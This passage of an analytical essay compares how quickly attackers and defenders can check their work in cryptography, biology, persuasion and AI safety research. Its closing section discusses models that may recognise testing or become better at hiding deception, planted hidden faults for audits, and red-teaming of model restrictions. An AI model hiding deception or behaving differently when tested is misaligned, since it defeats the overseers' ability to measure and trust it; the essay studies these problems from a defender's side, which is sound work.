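Two days after the lattice papers, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards at once. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

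Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which methods are weak. Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't say so.

Here the defender's slow steps take years. The attacker can also start early, by copying encrypted data today and decrypting it later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca describes the problem. Data is at risk if

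x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to change the encryption and z is how long it will be before somebody can break the old kind. Suppose a company's records must stay secret for ten years and attackers will be able to read them in eight. If the company takes four years to switch, the last records it sends under the old system will be readable for six years while they are still sensitive. Switching in one year cuts that to three. No switch, however fast, protects records that somebody has already copied.

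Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Britain's timetable still gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. However, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the new kind of encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. The official who gave that figure did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

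The US government also tried to slow the attack. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked the companies to pause their work on the problem after they said they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power. It is unclear whether they all did. A pause makes sense if attacks are arriving faster than anyone can replace the systems they threaten, but it helps only until a developer outside the agreement finds the same attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

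So far, cryptography has gone better for defenders than open-source software has, because the discoverers reported what they found and replacements already existed. Neither reason has much to do with whether attackers or defenders have the easier check. A discoverer who wanted to exploit the findings would have had the same 60 hours and $100,000 to work with.

### Biology and persuasion

In some fields a fast computer can't tell either side whether an attempt has worked.

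| Field | What an attacker has to check | What a defender has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether an exploit works: seconds | Whether a repair works, breaks nothing and reaches users: weeks or months |
| Cryptography | Whether an attack recovers the key: hours, if it can run at all | Whether every possible attack fails: never certain |
| Biology | Whether something works in living things: slow laboratory work | Whether a treatment is safe and effective in people: months or years |
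| Persuasion | Whether people react: hours | Whether a claim is true, and whether people believe the correction: hours to years |

A model can propose a molecule in seconds, but somebody then has to make and test it, which is slow and takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Nobody can train a model on five million such attempts, as DeepSeek did with mathematics and code. RLVR should therefore improve a model's skill in biology less than its skill at hacking, for both harmful and useful purposes.

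The defender still has the slower check, because an attacker doesn't need to show that anything is safe. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. US regulators authorised it eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 people. Better AI models could hardly have shortened the design stage, and measuring a year's protection would still take at least a year.

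Slow checks also hold back discovery more than imitation. A model can explain established methods without practice by drawing on what people have already written, so AI companies have a reason to keep restricting such help even if models remain poor at original biology. Defenders have some measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, protective masks and waste water monitoring. They can test these measures in advance and use them without having to design a treatment quickly.

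Persuasion is closer to software because people's reactions are quick and cheap to measure. Suppose one advert gets 5% of viewers to click and another gets 6%. A campaign needs to show each to about 8,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a large website can do in an afternoon. The campaign can then keep the better advert and test it against a new one. If false claims get more clicks, this process will favour them even if nobody decided to lie.

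Anyone who wants the adverts to be true has to check them another way. If 100 adverts make five factual claims each and each claim takes an hour to check, the work takes 500 hours, and some claims will have no settled answer. Models can do some of it, and fact-checkers can reuse a correction when a false claim recurs. But a system trained on people's reactions learns nothing from a correction unless its developers also reward accuracy.

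Clicks are a weaker measure of persuasion than they seem, because people can click without changing their minds, and those who do change their minds may change back before an election. Votes are secret and elections are rare, so a campaign that wants to train a model on votes has few useful results to learn from. Models could become superhuman at getting attention long before they are much better than people at changing behaviour. That would still be bad for public debate, but it is a different danger from mass control of opinion.

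### Safety research as a defence

AI companies also have to defend people against their own models, and the difference between the checks may be widest here. Researchers can test whether a new model is more capable with a few hundred tasks. Testing each model on about 350 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 60% to 70%.

Researchers who want to show that a model is safe may have to rule out behaviour that almost never happens. To be 95% confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 conversations without a single case. Even that would prove little if the conversations were unlike real use or if the model could tell it was being tested. When a method stops a model from getting caught deceiving people, the model's score is the same whether it has become honest or better at hiding its deception.

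AI can help with the parts of safety research where progress can be measured well, as the automated researchers at Anthropic did when they reduced ten known failures. But models do little better than guessing at choosing between safety proposals on TASTE. Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times faster, and that 80% of capability research is checkable but only 40% of safety research is. By Amdahl's law, capability research then goes 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.6 times. The percentages are guesses, but safety research falls behind whenever its checkable share is smaller, even if every researcher has the same models. A company could compensate by putting more people and computing into safety, or by slowing capability research.

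It could also make more of safety research checkable. One team can deliberately train a hidden fault into a model, ask another team or another model to find it, and check the answer against the known fault. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, though. Developers can also have one model try to get round the restrictions they place on another. Like any attacker, they can tell at once if an attempt succeeds, and they then know they have something to repair, but if it fails they need to know how thorough the attempt was, as the designers of a cipher do.
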